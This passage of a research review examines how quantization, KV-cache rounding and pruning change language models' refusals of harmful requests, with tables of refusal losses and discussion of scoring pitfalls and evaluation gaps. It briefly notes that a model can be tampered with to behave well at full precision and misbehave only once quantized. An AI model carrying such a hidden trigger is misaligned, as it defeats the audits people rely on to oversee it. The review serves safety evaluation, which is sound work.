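Keyword scoring, which looks for phrases like "I can't help", is prone to this. Abbas and colleagues began with a common version that searched the first 200 characters of each answer for 30 phrases. It missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or came after a long preamble. On 90 answers labelled by people, it found only a third of the refusals, but the researchers had deliberately included examples of both faults. Excluding those examples, it found 60%. A corrected version, which handled apostrophes and searched the whole answer, found 80%.

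*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that discarding 70% of the KV cache of Qwen2.5-3B after a long prompt lowered the keyword-scored refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts from 98.0% to 80.5%. The rate was 99.0% before and 99.5% after when scored by a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. A human annotator agreed with the classifier on 53 of the 56 answers where the two scorers disagreed, mostly because the model had declined without using a stock phrase. However, both scorers recorded a drop of about 4.5 points on a different set of harmful prompts, so a fall in keyword-scored refusals isn't always a scoring error.

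A non-refusal can also be harmless. Across their eight small models, Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding lowered the keyword-scored refusal rate by 4.7 points. After using the human labels to correct the count, they estimated that 2.6 of those points were harmful compliance, about 1.0 were harmless non-refusals, and 1.1 were refusals the scorer had missed. The estimate assumes that the scorer made errors about equally often at both precisions, and 100 labelled answers were too few to check this.

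Model judges avoid the problem of fixed phrases but disagree with people in other ways. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, a judge model with 14 billion weights rated 21.1% of replies harmful, while human labels implied a rate of 38.3%. Many replies hit the length limit just as they began to comply. The human annotator counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly started to deliver the harmful content, whereas the judge tended to count it only if that content actually appeared. The estimated rise in harmful replies at 4 bits was 6.2 percentage points from the judge's ratings and 19.4 (interval 6.0 to 33.4) from the human labels. Both show an increase, but its size is very uncertain, and Kaya was the only human annotator.

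Broken output can distort safety scores in either direction. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, pruned LLaMA-2-13B by magnitude and saw its toxicity score fall almost to zero, because the classifier rated gibberish as harmless. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, describes the opposite error, where a judge marks broken text as harmful compliance even though it would help nobody. A keyword scorer makes the same error if it counts every response without a refusal phrase as compliance.

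Suppose a compressed model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, gives usable help on 10 and produces gibberish on 30. If every non-refusal counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate is 40%. If the researchers drop the broken answers before scoring, as in the study of repeated layers, the attack success rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%, and the refusal rate rises from 60% to 86%. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) keeps broken answers in the total but counts them as neither refusal nor compliance, which gives 60% refused, 10% answered and 30% broken. This is the clearest of the three reports, because dropping the broken answers could make a badly damaged model look almost as good at refusing as an intact one.

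### Does stable quality imply stable safety?

People who compress models often check quality scores first and run few or no safety tests if the scores hold up. This shortcut works only if quality scores would reveal damage to the model's general ability, and if any compression that damages refusal also damages that ability.

Quality scores do reveal severe damage, but Xu and colleagues argued early on against relying on one of them, perplexity. They tested LLaMA-2 and a version tuned to follow instructions, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion weights, with four pruning methods and three quantization methods. As they pruned more weights, toxicity scores fell while bias on multiple-choice questions mostly stayed the same or rose. A single perplexity figure can't show that the two measures changed differently.

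Still, perplexity was a useful warning sign in much of that study. In LLaMA-2-13B it was significantly higher after pruning removed 30% of the weights, and the quantized models largely kept both their perplexity and their safety scores. Using quality scores to judge safety is harder to defend when a model's scores hold but its refusals fail.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for that case directly. It tested 51 combinations of model and format, of which six were baselines and 45 were compressed copies. The six models came from four families and had up to about 7 billion weights. The formats included a range of GGUF types plus 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The study ran the same tests on each copy and its baseline, which was the full-precision model where available and otherwise the highest-precision version tested.

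The quality scores were ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, BERTScore, which compares meaning, and a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar calls a row "hidden danger" if refusal falls by at least 10 points while quality improves or falls by no more than 2. A "near-hidden" row may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine rows met the first definition and one met the second.

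| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
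| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The largest refusal losses in the hidden-danger rows are slightly less hidden than the label suggests. An 8-point rise in BERTScore means the model's answers have changed a good deal, and anyone watching for movement in either direction would have noticed. But in the five hidden-danger rows where BERTScore moved by less than 2 points either way, refusal still fell by 12 to 23 points, which is enough to refute the assumption that refusal deteriorates only when ability does.

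Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across each model's formats. For all 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, were positively correlated in three models and negatively correlated in the other three. The mixed signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because if quality and safety were unrelated, each pairing would show mixed signs across six models about 97% of the time. They do suggest that quality and safety have no dependable relationship. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations have little statistical power and treats the hidden-danger rows as the decisive evidence.

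The danger was concentrated in certain formats.

| Format | Compressed copies | Hidden danger | Near-hidden | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 0 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 0 | 51.36 |

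Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers, compared with two of the 34 GGUF copies. The number of bits can't fully explain the difference, since 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ did far more harm than Q3_K_S and Q2_K, which average fewer than 4 bits. Faulty conversions could explain some of it. Both 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality and refusal together, and Kaya had to discard a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B that no longer worked properly. But a quality check would miss a faulty conversion that left quality scores intact.

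The scoring method may have affected these results. On one row, pattern matching and the judge model (Google's Gemma 3 12B) differed by 65 points on the refusal rate. The largest judged loss in the format table is also smaller than the largest loss in the row table, at 57 points compared with 68. Kadadekar therefore had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. The judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten dangerous rows changed category. Agreement was lower on truthfulness, at 73.8%. Both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes, so human labels would help.

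Kadadekar then tried to find the dangerous copies without a full safety evaluation. Probes of the models' internals mostly failed to pick them out, but the wording of refusals was more useful. Models that had lost refusals tended to open the remaining ones in more varied ways and to write longer ones. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four features of this wording: the share of refusals with the commonest opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. It is

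RTSI = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i from the baseline, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 across the study. The weight wᵢ is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43.

The index put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in the low-risk group and flagged all ten dangerous ones. The best single feature, the rate of distinct openings, flagged nine. But Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs on the same 45 copies, and the cross-validation held out one copy at a time rather than a whole model, so the index needs recalibrating before anyone applies it elsewhere. It also saves little work, because calculating it requires collecting the model's answers to harmful prompts, which is most of the work of a refusal test.

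Kadadekar is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the study covers only small models, English prompts and single exchanges. Larger models might keep their refusals better or worse. But the shortcut has to work for small models too, because those are the models people most often run on their own machines.

Even a sensitive quality score can miss a change in how a model treats harmful requests. Kaya measured how much probability each copy gave to the original model's own replies to harmless prompts, which is close to a direct measure of fidelity. With half of the 4-bit rounding error applied to Llama-3.2-3B, this score hardly changed, but the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. The example is limited, because the change was towards refusal and half-rounded models aren't distributed in practice. Quality scores are useful for rejecting badly damaged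 copies, but a good score doesn't show that a copy's refusals are intact.

### Does an evaluation of the full-precision model cover its copies?

Developers often test only the full-precision model and assume the results apply to the compressed versions. That is reasonable if compression leaves the tested behaviours nearly unchanged, which is mostly true at 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies had a significantly different rate of harmful replies after correction for multiple tests, and judged refusal in Kadadekar's 8-bit copies changed by at most 2.6 points. There are exceptions, such as SmolLM2-1.7B, which Abbas and colleagues found refused about 10 points more often with LLM.int8(). At 4 bits, the AWQ and GPTQ losses mean that developers can't generally assume test results carry over.

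The assumption is even weaker if someone has tampered with the model, because researchers have shown that a model can be made to behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization.

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version of a model tested. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, yet a single model may exist in many versions. Ferrara wants evaluators to record the precision and configuration they tested, and to include long, open-ended answers in several languages. Because developers choose calibration data to preserve ability, Ferrara doesn't expect better compression methods to protect fairness on their own. Ferrara's bias results support the paper's main argument less well than Kadadekar's refusal losses do, because whether bias grew with compression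 depended on the judge.

Precision labels overstate how far a build has been compressed, by 11 to 40% according to *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026). For example, the "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B uses 2.8 bits per weight. Ferrara's article based on the paper mistakenly states that labels understate compression "by a factor of three to 14", which is the paper's figure for how much quantization typically shrinks a model. The correction doesn't weaken the proposal, but it means an evaluation report should give the measured bits per weight as well as the label. The report should also name the software used to run the model, since Ferrara notes that two identical files can compute at different precisions in different programs.

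Kadadekar's figures suggest that testing every copy costs little for models of this size. Generating the safety answers for all 51 rows took about 35 hours on a graphics processor, and the first judge took another 15, so each row needed about an hour. The larger of the two processors cost $0.77 an hour to rent. The cost rises with the size of the model, and a developer can't repeat months of testing by human experts for every file. But giving a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts to both the original and the copy would have caught the large losses in Kadadekar's study.

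The number of builds is a bigger obstacle. Each of Kurt's thirteen GGUF versions of a single model could run with several cache settings. Testing only the smallest version in a family might be sensible, because among Kadadekar's GGUF versions the big changes in refusal appeared only below Q4_K_M. But that wouldn't cover other methods, as the AWQ and GPTQ results show. Developers also can't test copies that strangers make after release, so the people who upload them would have to. Naming the tested precision, as Ferrara asks evaluators to do, would take almost no work by comparison, and it would at least let someone downloading a 4-bit copy know that the published safety results came from a different version.

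## Whether refusal survives quantization, pruning and expert removal

Researchers who have tested compressed models disagree about whether refusal survives. Some found that 4-bit copies decline harmful requests about as often as the originals, while others found copies that refused less than half as often. The results depend on which models they tested, which parts they compressed and how they counted refusals.

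### An early comparison across methods

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, ICML 2024) compared two quantization methods (GPTQ and AWQ) with three pruning methods (magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda) and found quantized models more trustworthy than pruned ones. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognise danger, cites it for the finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. *Silent Alarm* adds that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

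Quantization's advantage over pruning is larger when the compressed copies are the same size. Rounding a 16-bit model to 4 bits cuts its memory to about a quarter. Pruning alone would have to delete about 81% of the weights to save as much, because the bitmask recording which weights remain also takes space. LLaMA-7B was already badly broken at 70%.

Trustworthiness covers much more than refusal, so the 2024 result provides little evidence about refusal itself. It also does not cover low-rank factorisation. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which examines privacy, adversarial robustness, ethics and fairness in low-rank models, called the trade-off between efficiency and trustworthiness underexplored.

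### Rounding the weights

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), by Kharinaev and colleagues, covers an unusually wide range of methods, four post-training and two that involve training. The researchers used them to make 66 quantized variants of four models, which they ran on four safety benchmarks. One benchmark was their own set of 1,067 difficult questions, for which people labelled 4,268 answers as safe or unsafe. That is only four answers per question, so automated scoring presumably covered the rest.

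No method was best across all the benchmarks, models and precisions. AWQ and QUIK did well at 4 bits, while AQLM and Q-PET did well at 2 bits, so a user can't assume that safety rankings at one precision will hold at another. The training-free methods could weaken safety, but the two methods that involve training, QLoRA and the straight-through estimator (which passes gradients through the rounding step as if no rounding had happened), did worse.

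Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, asked whether quantization does more harm when the software also picks tokens at random. Temperature (T) controls how random the choice is. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at T = 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. They tested nine chat models from six families at full precision, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models scored about 322,000 answers, roughly 2,000 for each of the 161 combinations.

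At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at full precision, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit rounding can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. Applying that conclusion requires testing how strong a model's refusals are before compressing it.

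Temperature mattered more. It made decisions in the vulnerable models much less stable, even where the average attack success rate hardly changed. The measure of instability reached 53.0% at T = 1. An average can miss this because a model with a 10% rate could always answer the same tenth of the requests or answer every request a tenth of the time.

Rounding and temperature did not compound. Prasad and Pal's index of their combined effect ran from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, meaning that the two together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and the model scores refusing higher by a gap g. The probability of complying is then

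p = 1 / (1 + e^(g/T)).

If rounding moves g from 0.5 to −0.5, the model goes from never complying to always complying at T = 0, but at T = 1 the probability of complying rises only from 38% to 62%. Randomness reduces the effect of rounding on requests near the boundary but increases it for requests further away. If g falls from 3 to 2, for example, nothing changes at T = 0, but at T = 1 the probability of complying rises from 5% to 12%. Whether the two settings compound therefore depends on how many of a model's requests lie near the boundary.

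Even a full-precision model's refusals vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts while varying the random seed and temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B, the flip rate, which tracks how often the outcome changes between runs, was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Changes of a few percent in a compressed copy's refusals may therefore be no larger than the original model's variation between runs.

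In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues compressed six chat models of 1 to 8 billion weights for use on local devices. They rounded the weights to 8 bits and to 4 bits. For the 4-bit versions they used NF4, a format that spaces its sixteen levels unevenly and needs no calibration data. They gave every version the same 100 harmful prompts at temperature 0 and classified each answer by keywords.

Li and colleagues report how many responses switched between answering and refusing, in either direction, and how many refusals were lost. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of prompts that the original model answered and the compressed copy refused.

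| Model | 8-bit: refusals lost | 8-bit: refusals gained | 4-bit: refusals lost | 4-bit: refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| All six (600 prompts) | 19 | 24 | 34 | 46 |

The 4-bit copies refused 12 more prompts in total than the originals did, so these figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", at least for the average refusal rate. Only two of the twelve copies changed their refusal rate significantly by McNemar's test. Both were copies of Llama-3.2-1B, and both refused more often. The models are less reliable on individual prompts, though. At 4 bits, Phi-3.5-mini changed its answer to 22 of the 100 prompts, and ten of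 those changes were towards complying.

The keyword list makes the gains hard to interpret. It has nine entries, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so it counts an answer that complies but adds a warning as a refusal. The study also cut answers off at 64 tokens, which is too short for some models to reach the harmful part or to change course and decline. Some of the gained refusals may be compliant answers with more cautious wording, and some of the lost ones may be refusals in words that aren't on the list. The article illustrates the danger with a 4-bit copy of Qwen-2.5-1.5B that complied with a request the original refused, but that model isn't one of the six in the table, and one answer can't establish a rate.

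### Rounding the KV cache

The largest losses of refusal appear in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, which rounded only the stored keys and values and left the weights unchanged. It tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts from five sets. AdvBench and HarmBench supplied 840 harmful requests, and XSTest mixed unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming. The models always chose the most probable token and could generate up to 256 tokens per answer.

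WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion weights, scored the answers. It agreed with another safety classifier on 93.0% of them. In a blind check, its agreement with human annotators was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the annotators was slightly higher, at 0.89.

The main measure is the share of prompts the original model refused but the compressed model complied with. Perplexity on ordinary text indicates whether an operator who monitored only quality would have noticed the change.

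| Model | Refusals lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% at 4 bits | 1,803 times the original's, already at 6 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% at 4 bits | 1.03 times the original's |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.7% at 3 bits, 58.1% at 2 bits | 31.0 at 3 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 bits | rises sharply at 2 bits |

Mistral-7B provides the best evidence that a model can lose refusals with little change in perplexity. Its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it complied with about one in seven of the AdvBench requests it had refused before compression. Qwen-2.5-7B lost far more refusals, but its perplexity rose by a factor of 1,803, so any quality check would have shown that the model was broken. Llama-3.1 kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits, although it became much worse at predicting text.

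Refusal usually collapses abruptly. Gemma-2-9B lost almost none of its refusals with a 3-bit cache and almost all of them with a 2-bit cache. Mixtral-8x7B, the only mixture-of-experts model among the nine studied most closely, weakened more gradually before losing 93.1% of its refusals at 2 bits. An operator who finds a small loss at 4 bits therefore can't assume that 3 bits will be only slightly worse.

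At 2 bits, some models also lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before quantization. A refusal rate averaged over both kinds of prompt would have made the 2-bit model look more cautious than the original, although it handled both kinds worse.

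The tests also covered conversations in which the harmful request comes after several exchanges. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in these conversations and Mistral-7B lost none. Mistral's result is surprising given its losses on single requests, and it suggests that a compressed model needs both kinds of test. Qwen's result adds less, because the 4-bit cache had already ruined its refusals on single requests.

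Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, but the researchers also tested vLLM with e5m2, an 8-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA hardware supports. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with e5m2, compared with 0.2% when they simulated evenly spaced 8-bit levels. The e5m2 format uses five bits for the size of the number and two for its leading digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so it stores 1.1 as 1. A more precise variant, e4m3, has eight values in the same range, and Qwen lost 7.1% of its refusals with it.

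That experiment shows that the problem can occur in practice, because it occurred without an extreme setting. However, the figure comes from the model family that was most sensitive to cache rounding in the simulations, and a different model might lose little at the same setting.

Operators who monitor speed may not notice the loss of refusals either. In speculative decoding, a small helper model proposes several tokens at a time and the main model accepts or rejects them, which speeds up text generation. When the main model, again Qwen, used a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The main model still accepted 23.5% of the proposals and the system still produced 17 tokens per second, both of which the researchers consider plausible for a working system.

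### Deleting individual weights

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported early on, in *Pruning for Protection*, that light pruning can increase refusals. They used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-weight models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2) to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, without fine-tuning them afterwards. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as cybercrime and hate speech, and placed each task inside ten jailbreak prompts, for a total of 2,250 requests.

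Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 150 hand-labelled answers to sort every response into refused, incomplete or correct. The classifier matched the human label on all 59 further examples. The researchers counted both incomplete and correct answers as successful jailbreaks, which makes their result more convincing, because a pruned model couldn't score better by producing irrelevant or garbled answers.

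LLaMA-2 Chat refused more often when pruned to as much as 20% sparsity, with an average gain of 8.5% across the five categories, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved up to 20%. Mistral, which had refused least before pruning, didn't improve. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning strengthens whatever safety training a model already has, and LLaMA-2 Chat had received the most.

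Hasan and colleagues also found that a pruned model assigns higher perplexity to the artificial language of jailbreak prompts, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to it. The gain may therefore come partly from refusing a style of writing, as with Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which also refused harmless requests in that style more often. Hasan and colleagues' seven ability tests, which cover knowledge, common sense, maths and reading, can't rule this out because they include no harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

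LLaMA-2 Chat kept most of its measured ability at 20% sparsity. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 48.3 to 47.5, and its school maths score fell from 19.7 to 18.2. At 30% sparsity, where refusal weakened, the maths score had dropped to 15.5, although the knowledge score still barely changed. Someone checking the ability scores carefully would therefore have had some warning.

The other safety tests in the study are much weaker evidence. When Hasan and colleagues put the AdvBench requests into their jailbreak prompts, the unpruned model already refused 5,699 out of 5,720. The model refused 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%, a difference of at most seven answers. They also ran an automated attack on ten requests, which succeeded on four against the unpruned model, none at 30% sparsity and four again at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact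 test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09 before any correction for the four sparsity levels they tried.

In their 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues also pruned the model by deleting the 10% or 20% of weights closest to zero, chosen across all layers except the last, and repeated the test with 100 harmful prompts. These are the changes in refusals relative to the original model.

| Model | 10% deleted: refusals lost | 10% deleted: refusals gained | 20% deleted: refusals lost | 20% deleted: refusals gained |
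|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| All six (600 prompts) | 28 | 35 | 44 | 40 |

Li and colleagues argue that refusal depends on small weights, which magnitude pruning deletes regardless of what they do. The data give this idea limited support. Five of the six models lost more refusals when the researchers doubled the sparsity from 10% to 20%, and at 20% Qwen-2.5-7B lost seven refusals for every two it gained. But no pruned copy's refusal rate changed significantly, and at 10% the copies refused slightly more prompts overall than the originals. The scoring has the same weaknesses as in the 4-bit test.

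Neither experiment tests pruning that saves much memory. With a bitmask, deleting 20% of the weights saves about 14% of the memory in a 16-bit model and nothing in a 4-bit one. Hasan and colleagues deleted only about 6% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, because they pruned 20% of the attention layers, which contain about a third of the model's weights. Their results show that light pruning needn't weaken refusal, but someone who prunes to fit a model on a smaller graphics card would have to delete far more.

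### Deleting experts

Expert pruning can save a lot of memory, but the evidence on how it affects refusal is indirect. Song and Zheng included safety prompts when they compared RAZOR with REAP. They calibrated on 2,048 examples from seven domains, leaving out safety, ordinary chat, creative writing and SQL to see how pruning affected subjects that the calibration text didn't cover.

They measured fidelity with reverse KL divergence, which compares the pruned model's next-token probabilities q with the original's probabilities p:

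KL = Σ q · ln(q / p), summed over the possible next tokens.

The researchers run the original and compressed models on the same reference text and average the difference between them over its tokens. For all four models they tested, RAZOR was closer to the original than REAP in most of the eight domains. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 with half the experts removed, it was closer in all eight, including safety. But on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with half the experts removed, RAZOR's average over the four held-out domains was 0.2% worse than REAP's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

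A model can be closer to the original on safety prompts and still fail to refuse. Suppose the original begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time and with compliance 5% of the time, while a pruned copy refuses 40% of the time and complies 60% of the time. The divergence at that first token is about 1.15, which is large. If the reference reply is a 100-token refusal, the copy may predict the other 99 tokens almost perfectly, because a refusal is easy to continue once it has begun. The average divergence over all 100 tokens is then only about 0.011, although the copy would comply with most such requests if it wrote the reply itself.

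Fidelity measures can also disagree. Song and Zheng removed half the experts and split the test text into 80 groups by model, domain type and routing concentration. RAZOR had lower divergence from the original model than REAP in 73 groups, but its perplexity was closer to the original's than REAP's was in only 47. Whether a pruned model "behaves like the original" on safety prompts therefore depends on the measure.

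Song and Zheng caution that agreement with the original model on safety prompts "does not establish safety or preservation of alignment", and they recommend separate safety tests before deploying a pruned model. None of their nine task benchmarks tests whether the model declines harmful requests.

Song and Zheng have published the eight pruned models, two for each original, so anyone with enough hardware could test directly whether refusal survives. They could give each pair the same harmful and harmless prompts and score the full replies. Until researchers report such tests across several models, results from rounding are a poor guide to expert pruning. Rounding changes every weight slightly, whereas expert pruning leaves most of the remaining weights unchanged but removes whole blocks of computation that the model may have used to recognise or decline a request.

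### Why the studies disagree

Which part of the model is compressed can matter more than the number of bits. Three models appear in both the edge-deployment study and the KV-cache study, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits (NF4), 100 prompts | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 refusals lost, 4 gained | 90.3% of refusals lost at 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 9 lost, 9 gained | 15.2% lost at 4 bits |
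| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 lost, 4 gained | 1.7% lost at 3 bits |

Qwen-2.5-7B kept its refusals better than Mistral-7B when Li and colleagues rounded the weights, but lost far more when Xu and colleagues rounded the cache. It therefore makes sense to call a model family "fragile" only under a particular compression method. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, but these are unlikely to explain a gap as large as Qwen's.

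The cache result probably depends largely on how the numbers share quantization scales. The main tests gave each token its own scale. KIVI, which scales the keys by channel, may cause much smaller losses at the same number of bits.

Refusal behaviour tends to change less in larger models than in smaller ones, but mainly within the same family. In the test by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to 6 prompts at 4 bits, while Llama-3.2-1B changed 21. In the cache test, Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. But Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% at 2 bits, so greater size can lower the precision at which refusals collapse but does not prevent the collapse. The pattern is less consistent across families. Gemma-2-2B lost fewer refusals at 4 bits than Mistral-7B, which is more than three times as large.

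The strength of a model's refusals before compression seems to matter too. SmolLM3-3B had the weakest refusals of the nine models that Prasad and Pal tested, and its refusals deteriorated most. LLaMA-2 Chat had the strongest refusals of the three models that Hasan and colleagues pruned, and its refusals improved most. Two experiments with different methods are too few to establish a rule, but researchers would probably find that refusal survives if they tested only well-aligned models, and that it doesn't if they tested weakly aligned ones.

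The effect of calibration data is harder to assess, because most of these experiments didn't vary it. In *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noted that early warnings about safety came from studies of a few methods that use no calibration data, and set out to test the mainstream methods more fully. Calibration data can't explain the losses Xu and colleagues found when they rounded the cache, because they used no sample text. Prasad and Pal found 4-bit AWQ mostly harmless, while Kadadekar found large losses of refusal in seven of 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Both methods need calibration data, so the use of such data doesn't explain the difference. The calibration text may have differed, but so did the models, and some of Kadadekar's copies may have been faulty conversions.

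The studies also disagree partly because they score responses differently. Prasad and Pal counted harmful answers, so a compressed copy that gave a useless reply instead of refusing would not have raised their attack success rate, though it would have lowered a refusal rate. The cache study's one-way measure would have counted the 34 refusals that Li and colleagues' 4-bit copies lost but not the 46 they gained.

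Some results are too large to be explained by differences in scoring. Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache. Unless it had refused very little before, its refusal rate would have fallen sharply even if it had started refusing every request it used to answer. The small differences at 8 and 4 bits do depend on how responses are scored. Comparing them fairly requires the same prompts, the same judge, a count of changes in both directions, and a second run of the full-precision model to measure how much its responses vary without compression.

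## Bias, truthfulness and deliberately removed knowledge after compression

Refusal tests consist mostly of harmful requests, so they can't detect a stereotype in the answer to a harmless question. They also can't show whether a model has regained knowledge that its developer trained it to lose. The studies that measured these properties directly found large changes in some compressed models and almost none in others.

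### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara gave the same prompts to Qwen3.6-27B at full precision and to several compressed builds of it. One of the tests used questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice set about social groups, where the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, if the text mentions an older and a younger man and the question is which of them struggles with computers, the right choice is that nobody can tell.

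In another test, the model writes free-form answers to 320 requests in eight languages, and a judge model decides whether each answer endorses a stereotype. In one request, a landlord asks for a message to tenants who are behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. The figures below are percentages of answers.

| Test | Full precision | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
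| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Refuses harmless requests that sound alarming | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Avoids stereotypes in multiple choice (BBQ) | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotypes in open answers, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotypes in open answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

Refusal and multiple-choice scores hardly move at any precision, yet Claude found a stereotype in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. (The 1.1-bit build is a Bonsai model, so it isn't an example of training-free compression.)

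These figures don't show that compression caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara didn't run the open-ended test on the full-precision model. The closest baseline is a smaller test of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, at 8 and 2 bits. Claude found stereotypes in 20 to 30% of each model's answers, and no model's rate differed between 8 and 2 bits by more than the margin of error. With only 60 answers per build, the test could have missed a sizeable change. Still, 8-bit copies usually behave much like their originals, so these models probably stereotyped about this often before compression. *StereoTales* (2026), which covers 23 models in ten languages, makes the related point that frontier models may still express bias when they write freely, even though they have nearly reached the maximum score on BBQ.

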